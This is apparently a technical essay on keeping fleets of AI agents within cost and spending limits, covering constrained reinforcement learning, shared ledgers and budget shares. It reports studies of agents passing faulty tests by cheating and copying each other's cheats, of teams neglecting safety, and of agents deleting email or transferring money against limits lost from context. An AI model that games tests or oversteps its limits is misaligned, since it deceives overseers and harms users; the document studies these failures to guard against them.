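Agents can also change one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. Their instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. Passing the faulty test therefore counted as cheating.

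When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

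Marking a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, a reviewing agent approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file copied it. Vaid suggests that agents take a visible cheat both as permission and as a method that works, so rejecting it removes the permission but they can still see the method.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work without any labels. With one planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. Warnings were much less effective after the check had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when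 the same cheat had no label.

Starting each episode without memory removed most of the carry-over of cheating from one problem to the next. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% otherwise. Starting without memory doesn't help, however, if every new agent reads the same shared file.

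Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments cover only one kind of task, in which honest work could not pass, so the percentages will not apply to refunds or purchases. But they show that an agent's rate of violations can change more than tenfold depending on what other agents have done. If a designer uses the solo rate of 7% for 100 agents, the ledger will record seven expected violations, but the expected number is 94 at the rate for agents that have seen an accepted cheat.

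### Diffused responsibility

Working in a team can make agents less careful even if none of them cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them.

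With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most 5 with two other models. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, 3 points. A model's results when working alone, or in a team on a different task, therefore don't predict how safely its teams will behave.

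Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis difference to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer worked on one part, and the teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice missed patients or try to fix the problem. Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84% of the difference. This figure is only suggestive, because the behaviours weren't assigned at random and the language model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome. The link was also weaker for the news task.

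The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one programmer who had the authority to change any part of the program. Having agents review one another's work, giving them a group chat, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help.

If nine agents each had an independent 50% chance of noticing that the fleet was near its limit, all nine would miss it only 0.2% of the time. Agents give much less protection when each assumes that watching the total is someone else's job. The ledger should therefore check the total, and a named person or agent should handle anything it rejects.

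### What correlation does to a summed budget

Suppose each of n agents has a loss with standard deviation σ, and any two losses have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average total doesn't depend on ρ, but its standard deviation is

σ · √( n · (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) ).

| Correlation | 50 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7σ | 32σ |
| 0.1 | 17σ | 318σ |
| 1 | 50σ | 1,000σ |

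Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the total for 1,000 agents fluctuate ten times as much as it would if they were independent. Suppose the shop refunds $50 in 10% of conversations and nothing in the rest, for an average of $5. If 1,000 conversations were independent, the total would almost never exceed the $8,794 calculated earlier. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about $4,800. The total could then plausibly exceed $8,794, which is less than one standard deviation above the average of $5,000.

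What a budget still guarantees depends on what each charge measures. For a set of actions fixed in advance:

| Each charge is | If losses are correlated |
|---|---|
| The largest possible loss | The total loss stays within the budget |
| The average loss | The average total stays within the budget, but one bad day can far exceed it |
| The expected shortfall | The expected shortfall of the total stays within the budget |
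| The 95th percentile of the loss | No guarantee |
| The chance of a violation | The chance of at least one stays within the budget, but many can happen at once |

Every row depends on the charges staying right when the agents run together. They don't if the agents influence one another, as in Vaid's experiments, or if an alert changes the losses and the charges are based only on ordinary days. Charging the largest possible loss is the safest choice because that loss, such as the price of an order, usually depends on the action and not on why the agent took it. In Mohammadi's simulation, charging the full price would admit $250,000 of orders instead of $481,000, but the loss could never exceed the tolerance.

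A company can recover some of that capacity by counting orders at full value only when they respond to a common trigger. It might set aside $100,000 of the $250,000 for such orders and count all others at 52% of their value. The remaining $150,000 would cover about $288,000 of ordinary orders, raising the total to about $388,000, and no single alert could cost more than $100,000. But the software has to recognise which orders have a common trigger, and Mohammadi regards this as unsolved. Orders the software can't classify should count at full value.

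Limiting how much the fleet can have reserved at one time also helps if the harm is discovered quickly. Suppose the shop keeps each refund reserved until staff have checked it, never allows more than $200 to be reserved, and stops all refunds once staff find $500 of wrong ones. A fault that affects every copy can then cost at most $700, however many copies there are. This would not work for disclosures, which may take months to be discovered.

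The shop can also reduce agents' influence on one another by restricting what each can read about the others. A refund agent needs to know how much of a customer's budget is left, but not how another agent justified an earlier refund. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, but did not test whether removing rejected work from the shared file would stop the spread. Until someone tests this, it is safer to assume that agents will copy whatever they can see, and to set the charges accordingly.

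## Train an agent under a total cost limit

Training can teach the agent to spend a limited budget well and to reach its limit less often. A ledger can block a refund, but it doesn't determine which refunds are worth paying. If the shop's agent pays $50 for every small complaint, the budget may run out before a customer with a serious complaint writes in.

The usual model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as the conversation so far and the customer's order history. It chooses an action, receives a reward, incurs a cost, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The cost of an episode with H steps is

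C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) states the standard goal as finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those with E[C] ≤ d. E[C] is the average cost over all the ways an episode can go, and d is the limit.

Many training methods maximize the agent's reward minus its cost multiplied by a weight λ. They raise λ while the average cost is above the limit d and lower it while the average is below. If λ is 0.1 per dollar, a $50 refund has to bring at least 5 units of reward to be worth paying. These methods adjust λ using only the average cost, so they treat two agents with the same average alike, even if one has far worse episodes.

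### Four limits that are easy to confuse

Tetteh and Fleming describe an agent with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average is 10, so it passes a limit of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times that much. Whether the agent is acceptable depends on which limit the designer had in mind:

| Limit | Condition | The agent in the example |
|---|---|---|
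| Average cost of an episode | E[C] ≤ 25 | Passes, with an average of 10 |
| Cost of every episode | C ≤ 25, always | Fails in 10% of episodes |
| Average total over 100 episodes | E[C₁ + … + C₁₀₀] ≤ 2,500 | Passes, with an average of 1,000 |
| Total over 100 episodes, almost always | Pr[C₁ + … + C₁₀₀ > 2,500] ≤ 1 in 100,000 | Passes if the episodes are independent |

The total exceeds 2,500 only if more than 25 of the 100 episodes are costly. If the episodes are independent, the chance of that is about 4 in a million. But if a shared cause, such as the faulty software update described earlier, makes either all the episodes costly or none, the total is 10,000 with probability 10%. The agent then fails the last limit badly, while its results on the other three stay the same.

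The limit on the average total is weaker than the limit on each episode's average if the agent changes over time. An agent that averages 45 for 50 episodes and 5 for the next 50 has an average total of 2,500, but it breaks the limit on each episode's average in the first 50. A limit on the cost of every episode is the strictest of the four, because any agent that meets it also meets the other three, but it still lets the total cost grow by up to 25 with every new episode.

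### The cost of the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming measure how bad the worst episodes are with expected shortfall, which they call conditional value at risk. They average the cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which gives 100 for the agent in the example, and count an agent as *tail-safe* if this average is within the limit. Expected shortfall is subadditive, so the total cost of 100 tail-safe episodes has an expected shortfall of at most 2,500, even if the episodes go wrong together.

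They tested agents in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals or press buttons, and it incurs a cost at each step in which it touches a hazard. In the locomotion tasks, it must run, and it incurs a cost of 1 at each step above a speed limit. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the limit on its total cost is 25. They ran each trained agent for 100 more episodes and recorded every episode's cost.

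On three navigation tasks, none of five standard algorithms designed to limit average cost produced a tail-safe agent. The worst 10% of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. On the simplest task, three of the algorithms earned a reward of about 25 but exceeded even the limit on average cost, averaging 47 to 52. A fourth kept its average cost to 19, but it earned a reward of only 2.9, and its worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 139.

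Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter training, including methods that penalise the tail directly. In 38 training runs on two navigation tasks, stricter penalties pushed the reward towards zero without making the tail safe. The agents had mostly stopped doing the task and still had some terrible episodes.

Results were much better on the locomotion tasks. One algorithm, OQ-SAC, was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. Simpler versions of it also worked, as did ordinary training with a lower limit on the average.

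Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and useful. On the two running tasks they examined, OQ-SAC earned high rewards and stayed within the limit in at least 99.5% of episodes. On a button-pressing task, only 7% of its episodes were both safe and well rewarded. Arithmetic supports the idea, because if more than 10% of episodes cost over 25, all of the worst 10% do. An agent therefore needs at least 90% safe episodes to be tail-safe. If most of the useful episodes are unsafe, it can reach that share only by giving up on the task.

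This explanation is tentative. The tail was controllable in every running task but in no navigation task, so something else about navigation could be responsible. Most results come from three training runs, and each estimate of the tail uses ten episodes.

A different method suggests that agents may be able to stay within a cost limit on navigation tasks. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the best policy under a limit on average cost can be a mixture of frequent, overcautious episodes and rare catastrophes. They limit only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget, so low-cost episodes can't offset high-cost ones. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average excess fell almost to zero, with a fairly small loss of reward. A version of the same agent trained with a limit on average cost sometimes incurred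 more than twice the budget.

A small average excess also limits the average cost of the worst episodes. If the excess averages 1 over all episodes, it averages at most 10 over the worst 10%. With a budget of 25, those episodes cost at most 35 on average. Tetteh and Fleming did not test this method, so their negative results don't rule it out.

Before tightening the agent's limit, the shop can look at the agent's safe conversations. If the agent solves most customers' problems in conversations with small refunds, a stricter limit can remove those with large refunds. If it solves problems only by paying large refunds, a stricter limit will mostly teach it to stop helping.

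### One budget for all episodes

None of this training directly limits the total cost over many episodes. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) provides a model that does, for a simpler problem. A learner repeatedly picks from a fixed list of options, each with an unknown average reward and cost. It has a total budget for each resource, and the process ends once it exceeds any of these budgets.

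Under a total budget, always choosing the same option can be a poor plan. Suppose the shop has 100 vouchers and 100 spare kettles, and either one satisfies a customer. An agent that always offers vouchers satisfies 100 customers before the vouchers run out, while one that alternates satisfies 200. Badanidiyuru and colleagues note that the best choice generally depends on how much of each resource remains.

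Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020) extended this to whole episodes in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*. Their agent has one budget B for K episodes and has to learn the environment as it goes. It may begin an episode with a *null action*, which earns no reward and uses none of the budget. In the shop, the null action would be passing the customer straight to a member of staff, as long as staff time has its own budget.

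The obvious plan is to aim for an average cost of B/K per episode. But the agent is still learning, so its estimates are off and its total can overshoot. Suppose that, with high probability, the total overshoots its target by at most A. Brantley and colleagues have the agent aim for

(1 − ε)·B/K, with ε = A/B.

The total over K episodes is then at most

K·(1 − ε)·B/K + A = B − A + A = B.

With high probability, the agent now stays within the total limit, whereas the earlier guarantee allowed some overspending. If the shop has $50,000 for 10,000 conversations and A is $5,000, the agent should aim for $4.50 per conversation instead of $5.

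The null action ensures that some policy can meet the tighter target, because the agent could follow the best policy in a fraction 1 − ε of episodes and do nothing in the rest. Brantley and colleagues prove that the reward lost per episode is at most 2A/B times the largest possible reward, or 20% in this example.

The theorem requires B to be larger than A, which grows with the square root of K. It therefore suits a large shared budget better than a small personal one. Alice's lifetime allowance of about ten conversations is too small for an agent to learn by trial and error.

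The bound on A is also far too large for realistic agents. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is H^2.5 · S · √A′ · √K, where S is the number of states and A′ the number of possible actions. With only 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, this is 100,000·√K. Costs are at most 1 per step, so the total cost can never exceed 10·K, and a budget above that has no effect. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful until K exceeds about 100 million episodes. A language model can be in vastly more than 100 states, so the proof doesn't usefully apply to it.

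The shop can still use the method. It can measure how much earlier training runs went over budget, aim below the budget by that amount, and use a filter to stop the agent if the margin turns out to be too small. The margin is only an estimate, but the filter keeps the agent within the budget, and because of the training, the filter rarely has to stop it.

### Budgets that hold at every moment

A total budget lets the agent spend everything early. With $5,000 for 1,000 conversations, the agent can pay $5,000 in the first 100 and refuse refunds in the other 900. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) studies a stricter rule for the simpler problem with a fixed list of options. If c is the average allowance per round, the total spent after t rounds may not exceed c·t, for any t.

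If the agent's allowance grows by $5 with each conversation, it can pay at most $500 over the first 100 conversations. It can't pay a full $50 refund until the tenth conversation, when the allowance reaches $50.

One way to enforce the rule is to use any ordinary algorithm and skip a round whenever the next choice might break the limit. Elumar and colleagues explain that this wastes opportunities because the ordinary algorithm uses the allowance as fast as it arrives, so it stays close to the limit and often has to skip. Their algorithm is designed to use slightly less than the allowance. This builds a reserve for high-cost but valuable choices, so it rarely has to skip.

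They measure the result by *regret*, the reward lost compared with a benchmark that knows all the averages in advance. Regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, the same rate earlier work achieved with an ordinary total budget. In their simulations, the algorithm also earned considerably more than the version that simply skips.

The rule prevents early overspending but not a later burst of spending. After 1,000 conversations without a refund, the agent is allowed to spend $5,000 at once, as with a daily budget that carries over. A shop that wants to prevent this also needs a spending limit over a rolling window.

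### Violations that cancel

Papers on constrained reinforcement learning often prove that an algorithm's *constraint violation* grows slowly during training. This can mean two very different things. Let Jₖ be the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode k. The net violation over K episodes is

(J₁ − d) + (J₂ − d) + … + (J_K − d),

while the positive violation counts only the episodes over the limit:

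max(0, J₁ − d) + max(0, J₂ − d) + … + max(0, J_K − d).

Suppose the limit is 1 and the expected cost alternates between 0 and 2. The differences alternate between −1 and +1, so after any even number of episodes K, the net violation is zero but the positive violation is K/2. After 1,000 episodes, the algorithm has broken the limit 500 times with a net violation of zero.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) named this problem "error cancellations". In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain that it comes from the way common algorithms work, not just from a loose proof. While the penalty λ is low, the agent exceeds the cost limit, so the algorithm raises λ. The agent then becomes too cautious, the algorithm lowers λ, and the cycle repeats. The average over all these policies approaches the best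 one, but the policy in use at any time may not.

Whether cancelling matters depends on the harm. If the shop only cares about its total spending, a conversation that costs $0 makes up for one that costs $2, and the net violation is the right measure. But if the limit protects whoever is affected by each episode, the net violation is the wrong measure, because a safe episode does not undo the harm in another. Müller and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a wall, where driving carefully in the next episode does not repair the damage.

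Algorithms that bound the positive violation now exist. The table gives their rates, with the constants left out:

| Algorithm | Growth of positive violation | For K = 10,000 | Growth of lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, 2020 | √K | 100 | √K |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | 5,200 | K^0.93 |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | √K | 100 | √K |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | Almost none | – | K^(5/6), or 2,150 |

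The 2020 algorithm has a good rate but must solve a large optimisation problem in every episode. Müller and colleagues gave the first such guarantee for the faster algorithms that adjust a penalty on cost, by adding terms that damp the swings. Their rate is barely better than that of the alternating agent, whose positive violation after 10,000 episodes is 5,000. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues then reached a rate of √K with a fast algorithm in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024). If the constant were 1, at most 1,000 of 10,000 episodes could exceed the limit by 0.1 or more at that rate.

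Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add a safety margin to the limit. The margin is wide at first and shrinks as the agent learns. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a fixed margin. With the shrinking margin, the positive violation hardly grows, but the agent gives up much more reward while learning. The algorithm from Zuo and colleagues also settles on a single good policy. They say the guarantee of Stradi and colleagues covers only an average of the policies tried, which is less useful to a company that wants to deploy the last one.

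An algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) has no violation in any episode, as long as its confidence bounds hold. It mixes each new policy with one that is known to be safe. If the safe policy has an expected cost of β and the new one could cost as much as w, the algorithm follows the safe policy with probability

λ = (w − α)/(w − β),

where α is the limit (and λ is now a probability, not a price). With a limit of 1, a safe policy that costs 0.5 and a new one that might cost 3, λ is 0.8. The expected cost is then at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. As the agent learns more about the new policy, w falls and the agent can use it more often.

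"No violation" here still refers to expected cost, as does every rate in the table. In one episode out of five, the agent follows a policy that may cost three times the limit. The agent that costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest has an expected cost of 10 in every episode, so under a limit of 25 its positive violation is zero. An algorithm can therefore stop violations from cancelling between episodes and still let low-cost and high-cost outcomes cancel within the average for one episode.

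### Put the remaining budget in the state

An agent can't adapt to a budget that it doesn't know about. If a customer asks for a $50 refund, the right response may depend on whether $200 or $60 is left, but the conversation looks the same either way. The remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state. Sootla and colleagues developed a well-known version, Sauté RL, in 2022. As Tetteh and Fleming implement it, training works as follows:

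1. Start the episode with z = 1, meaning that the whole budget d is left.
2. Show the agent both the ordinary state and z, and let it choose an action.
3. If the action costs c, subtract c/d from z.
4. If z is below zero, replace the reward for that step with a penalty.
5. Train the agent with any ordinary reinforcement learning method.

With a budget of $200, a $50 refund lowers z, the fraction of the budget left, from 1 to 0.75. The agent can learn to be generous when z is 0.75 and careful when it is 0.1. It is also trained on each episode's actual cost, so a cheap episode can't make up for an expensive one.

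An agent that knows its budget can still exceed it. This method was one of the four kinds of stricter training that failed on the navigation tasks. The penalty only discourages the agent from exceeding the budget, and the agent may notice too late that every way forward has a high cost.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, address this by estimating, for each action, the expected cost from that point on if the agent keeps later costs as low as possible. The agent may take the action only if this estimate fits within the remaining budget. If nothing is random, subtracting each cost from the budget is enough to keep the total within the limit.

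When costs are random, exact subtraction can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose $10 is left and the agent offers to cover return postage, which is free half the time and $20 the other half. The expected cost is $10, so the rule allows the offer. If the postage is $20, the agent has made a promise it can't pay for.

Brahmanage and Kumar therefore adjust the budget for luck. Leaving out the discount they apply to later costs, their rule is

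new budget = lowest expected cost from the new state + (old budget − lowest expected cost of the action taken).

In the postage example, the new budget is $20 if the postage costs $20 and $0 if it is free. The average is still $10, and the expected cost provably stays within the original limit. But half the time the agent spends $20 from an original budget of $10, so the method works for a limit on the average but not for a promise never to exceed $10. A shop that has made such a promise has to count the offer as costing $20 from the start.

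The method learns entirely from recorded data, so the agent doesn't have to make dangerous mistakes to learn. On 38 simulated tasks in three groups, its average cost in each group was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. Of four competing methods, only one also kept its average within the limit in all three groups, and it earned much less reward on the driving tasks. These figures are averages over episodes, so they don't show how often single episodes exceeded the limit.

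Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses the remaining budget to check each action of an agent that is already trained. The largest permitted cost for the next action is

remaining budget / remaining steps,

reduced further in heavy or changing traffic. If the agent's choice costs more, the software substitutes a safer action. As long as a cheap enough action always exists and the software predicts costs correctly, the total can't exceed the budget. In four driving simulations, the average collision rate fell from 0.082 to 0.007.

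Dividing the budget evenly suits driving, where risk comes in small amounts at every step, but it doesn't suit refunds. With $200 and 100 steps left, the rule allows only $2 for the next step. Even if the agent spends nothing, it can't pay a $50 refund until four steps remain, although the budget could cover four of them from the start.

If the agent takes the budget as an input, a company can also change the budget without retraining the agent. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained one agent over a range of budgets and then tested it at different ones. Its reward rose with the budget, and a plot of the two shows how much reward each increase adds. The shop could use such a plot to choose between budgets of $150 and $200 per customer.

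### What breaks if the budget resets

The methods of Tetteh and Fleming and of Tomashevskiy restart the count with each episode. This is correct for limiting the cost of an episode, which is their purpose. But if the $200 is meant to be a customer's monthly limit, each new chat renews it, just as a new session renews Docker's spending cap.

Resetting the budget during training also encourages the agent to spend on anything that still brings some reward, because money left at the end of an episode is worthless to it. Suppose $50 is left for two conversations, enough for only one refund, and a refund would bring 1 unit of reward in the first and 3 in the second. An agent trained with a fresh budget for each conversation gives the refund in the first. An agent learns to wait only if its training also counts the reward from later conversations.

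Passing in the true balance only after training is not enough either. An agent that began every training episode with z = 1 saw low balances only late in an episode. It has never started a conversation with $10 left, and may handle that badly. Training with many starting budgets avoids this. Brahmanage and Kumar do so by pairing each recorded step with a randomly chosen budget that is large enough for the action taken.

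The most direct solution is to carry the count over. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, do this for an agent that runs continuously. Their algorithm divides time into blocks, which it calls episodes, and makes a new plan for each. The running total z of costs above or below the allowance continues from one block to the next. At each step, the agent's reward becomes

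reward − [Φ(new z) − Φ(old z)],

where Φ is zero if the agent is within its allowance and rises as it goes further over. The agent pays for each increase in Φ and gets the payment back if it later reduces the overrun. Over the whole run, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, and what remains is the penalty for the final overrun. Splitting the run into blocks therefore can't hide anything.

After T steps, both the lost reward and the net violation are at most proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The overrun per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total overrun can keep growing. The proof assumes a small number of states and known costs. Because Yu, Bae and Lee let costs below the limit offset later costs above it, their result limits the net total but not the harm in any one block.

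For a monthly limit, the shop could train the agent on simulated months, with all of a customer's conversations in one long episode that keeps a single balance. A limit on each episode's cost would then limit the monthly total. This makes training harder because the agent has to connect a refund on the 3rd with a shortage on the 28th. In deployment, the agent also needs the correct balance at the start of each conversation, which a stateless agent can get only from the ledger.

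## Enforce the total when the agent has no memory

A small example shows the value of knowing the balance. Suppose the shop can afford one free courier delivery today, and the agent has a chance to offer it in each of two conversations. In each, the delivery is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1 to the customer, and the agent learns which before deciding.

If the agent can check a ledger, the first run offers the delivery when it is worth 10 and otherwise leaves it for the second run. The second run then uses it whatever it is worth, which averages 5.5. The overall average is

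½ · 10 + ½ · 5.5 = 7.75.

Without a ledger, the shop can decide in advance that only the first run may offer the delivery, which yields 5.5. Runs that can't communicate can't do better without risking an overrun. The two values are independent, so if each run offers the delivery in some cases, both will offer it on some days.

Identical runs that have no information about each other can't even divide the permission this way. They follow the same rule, so if it ever lets one act, it will sometimes let both act, and the only safe rule is never to act.

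| Arrangement | Average value | Chance of two deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger, and the first run holds out for a 10 | 7.75 | 0 |
| Ledger, first come, first served | 5.5 | 0 |
| Delivery assigned to one run in advance | 5.5 | 0 |
| Identical runs that never act | 0 | 0 |
| Identical runs that act on a fifth of the 10s | 2 | 1% |
| Identical runs that act on every 10 | 10 | 25% |

(The last two averages count both deliveries when two go out.)

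The second row shows that a ledger helps only if the agent has learned to save the budget for a better use. With such an agent, the ledger's advantage grows with the number of runs. Over ten runs, the ledger yields 9.99 on average, while a delivery assigned in advance still yields 5.5.

### A ledger, a fixed share or a ban

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If agents lose contact with one another, an unassigned unit of budget can't stay available to all of them, because none can tell whether another has already used it. A stateless agent is always cut off from its other runs, so it needs an outside ledger, a fixed share of the budget, or a ban on the action.

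A ledger makes the best use of the budget, but every action that draws on the budget has to pass through it, and the agent has to refuse those actions whenever it can't reach the ledger. Checking the ledger also takes time. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, note that coordination between data centres around the world can take hundreds of milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a refund, but it matters for a service that makes thousands of small decisions a second.

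Their alternative is a fixed share. In their example, a counter starts at 40 and must never fall below 10, so the system can give out 30 units. Three data centres each receive the right to give out 10 without contacting the others. A centre that runs out can request a transfer. Each centre's records always include what it has used or transferred away, and can be out of date only about what it has received, so they never overstate its share.

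With fixed shares, one centre may turn customers away while the other two have units to spare, and transferring units requires the centres to coordinate after all. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes dividing a budget equally, by expected difficulty or by negotiation, with 10–15% held in reserve and unused shares returned to the pool. With a $200 budget, four agents and a 10% reserve, each agent gets $45. Zhu and Wang warn of double counting when shares are recombined. If two agents each pass a helper a reference to the same $50, the helper has $50 to spend, not $100.

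With stateless agents, each share must belong to a single episode, and the software must not start another episode once all the shares have been used.

A ban on an action needs no record of past runs and holds over any number of them. The shop can enforce it by not giving the agent the tool. A ban also loses all the action's benefits, so it suits actions that are rarely useful or that do unacceptable harm even once. For example, the shop could let its agent read one customer record at a time but never export the whole database.

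### Why the agent should not keep its own accounts

A company could instead write the limit into the agent's instructions and let the agent keep count. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the first part, writing the limit into the instructions. They gave a small open model, qwen3-coder-30B, 136 programs to repair and ran it four times on each program under each condition. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

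| Condition | Average tokens used | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 10,088 | 73.5% |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| Budget enforced but not stated | 630 | 53.5% |
| Budget enforced and stated | 609 | 57.9% |
| Budget enforced, with an irrelevant sentence instead | 602 | 60.7% |

When the software only stated the budget, the model used about six times that amount. Enforcing the budget worked but lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. Telling the model about an enforced budget helped no more than telling it something irrelevant, and adding a running countdown made no difference either. A stronger model might make better use of the information, but the company would still need to enforce the budget.

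Stronger models also misjudge how many tokens they are about to use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models on four kinds of task, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every turn to estimate how much more it would need. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On runs that went on to fail, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run when the model predicted it would fail saved 28–64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by at most 4.2 points. A company can therefore use an agent's estimates to save money, but it can't rely on them as charges in a ledger.

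An agent can also overlook a limit that is still in its context. In the main example in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before it deletes any email. The agent does so. After a long, harmless conversation about other things, the user asks it to continue with the inbox, and it deletes emails without approval.

The study tested seven models on 103 such scenarios. Each scenario had four versions, with a short or long conversation in between and with or without a reminder of the limit from the user at the end. With a long conversation, GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the limit in 12.4% of runs without the reminder and 1.0% with it. With a short conversation, the rate was 1.0% either way. The strict measure counts only matched pairs in which the model was safe with the reminder and unsafe without it. That rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5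 and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across the models. The long conversations had only about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models can read.

The study also proves that if the chance of a violation at each opportunity never falls below some fixed level above zero, a violation will eventually occur with probability 1. Reminders lower that chance but do not eliminate it, so the study's defence adds the relevant limits back into the conversation as reminders and also checks each action before it takes effect. Together, reminders and checks reduced the strict measure to zero for GPT-5.5. For the weakest performer, Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 27.8% to 3.7% with reminders alone, 1.7% with checks alone and 1.9% with both. Some failures remained because a language model still had to extract the limits from the conversation.

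### Limits lost from summaries and long sessions

Long-running agents also lose limits altogether, because when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary that may leave out a rule. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens next, using five models, 16 simulated workplaces and 1,800 runs. Every task was legitimate, and the agent always had a permitted way to finish or stop safely.

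In six of the workplaces, agents that could see their limits took an available forbidden action in 9% of runs, compared with 55% when the summary omitted the limits. In the other ten, where agents were under pressure to finish, they did so in 62% of runs without the limits and in none with them. In customer refunds, one of these ten, agents without the limits transferred money without authorisation in 48% of runs. Summarising alone did no harm in four workplaces, where agents committed no violations when the summary kept the limits but committed them in 87% of runs when it left the limits out.

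Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their figures don't show how often real summaries lose them. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, let models write the summaries. Seven models each did nine tasks, three times per condition. No model broke a rule while the rule's full text was in the conversation, but after one summary, models broke rules in 30% of runs. Violations rose by 43 percentage points for a rule against purchases above $100 but did not rise for a rule against disclosing a customer's social security number, probably because models refuse to do that even without a rule.

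The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The summaries were deliberately short, and longer ones lost fewer rules. Violations fell to zero when the software added the rule back after each summary, which took only about 47 tokens. This is worth doing, but it preserves the rule and not the running total. An agent with a daily limit of $250 also needs a record of the $180 it has already spent.

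Limits can also weaken when no summary is involved. Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models for *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. Each model read a list of formatting rules early in a technical conversation and wrote a report some turns later. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time, so a manager who checked only for that number would have missed the violations.

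Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but the evidence is limited despite the many trials. Only four models have results for each rule, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, kept nearly every rule throughout. Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral hardly ever broke the ban on the word "however", even late in the conversation. Nobody has yet tested whether a spending limit decays like a ban on bullet points.

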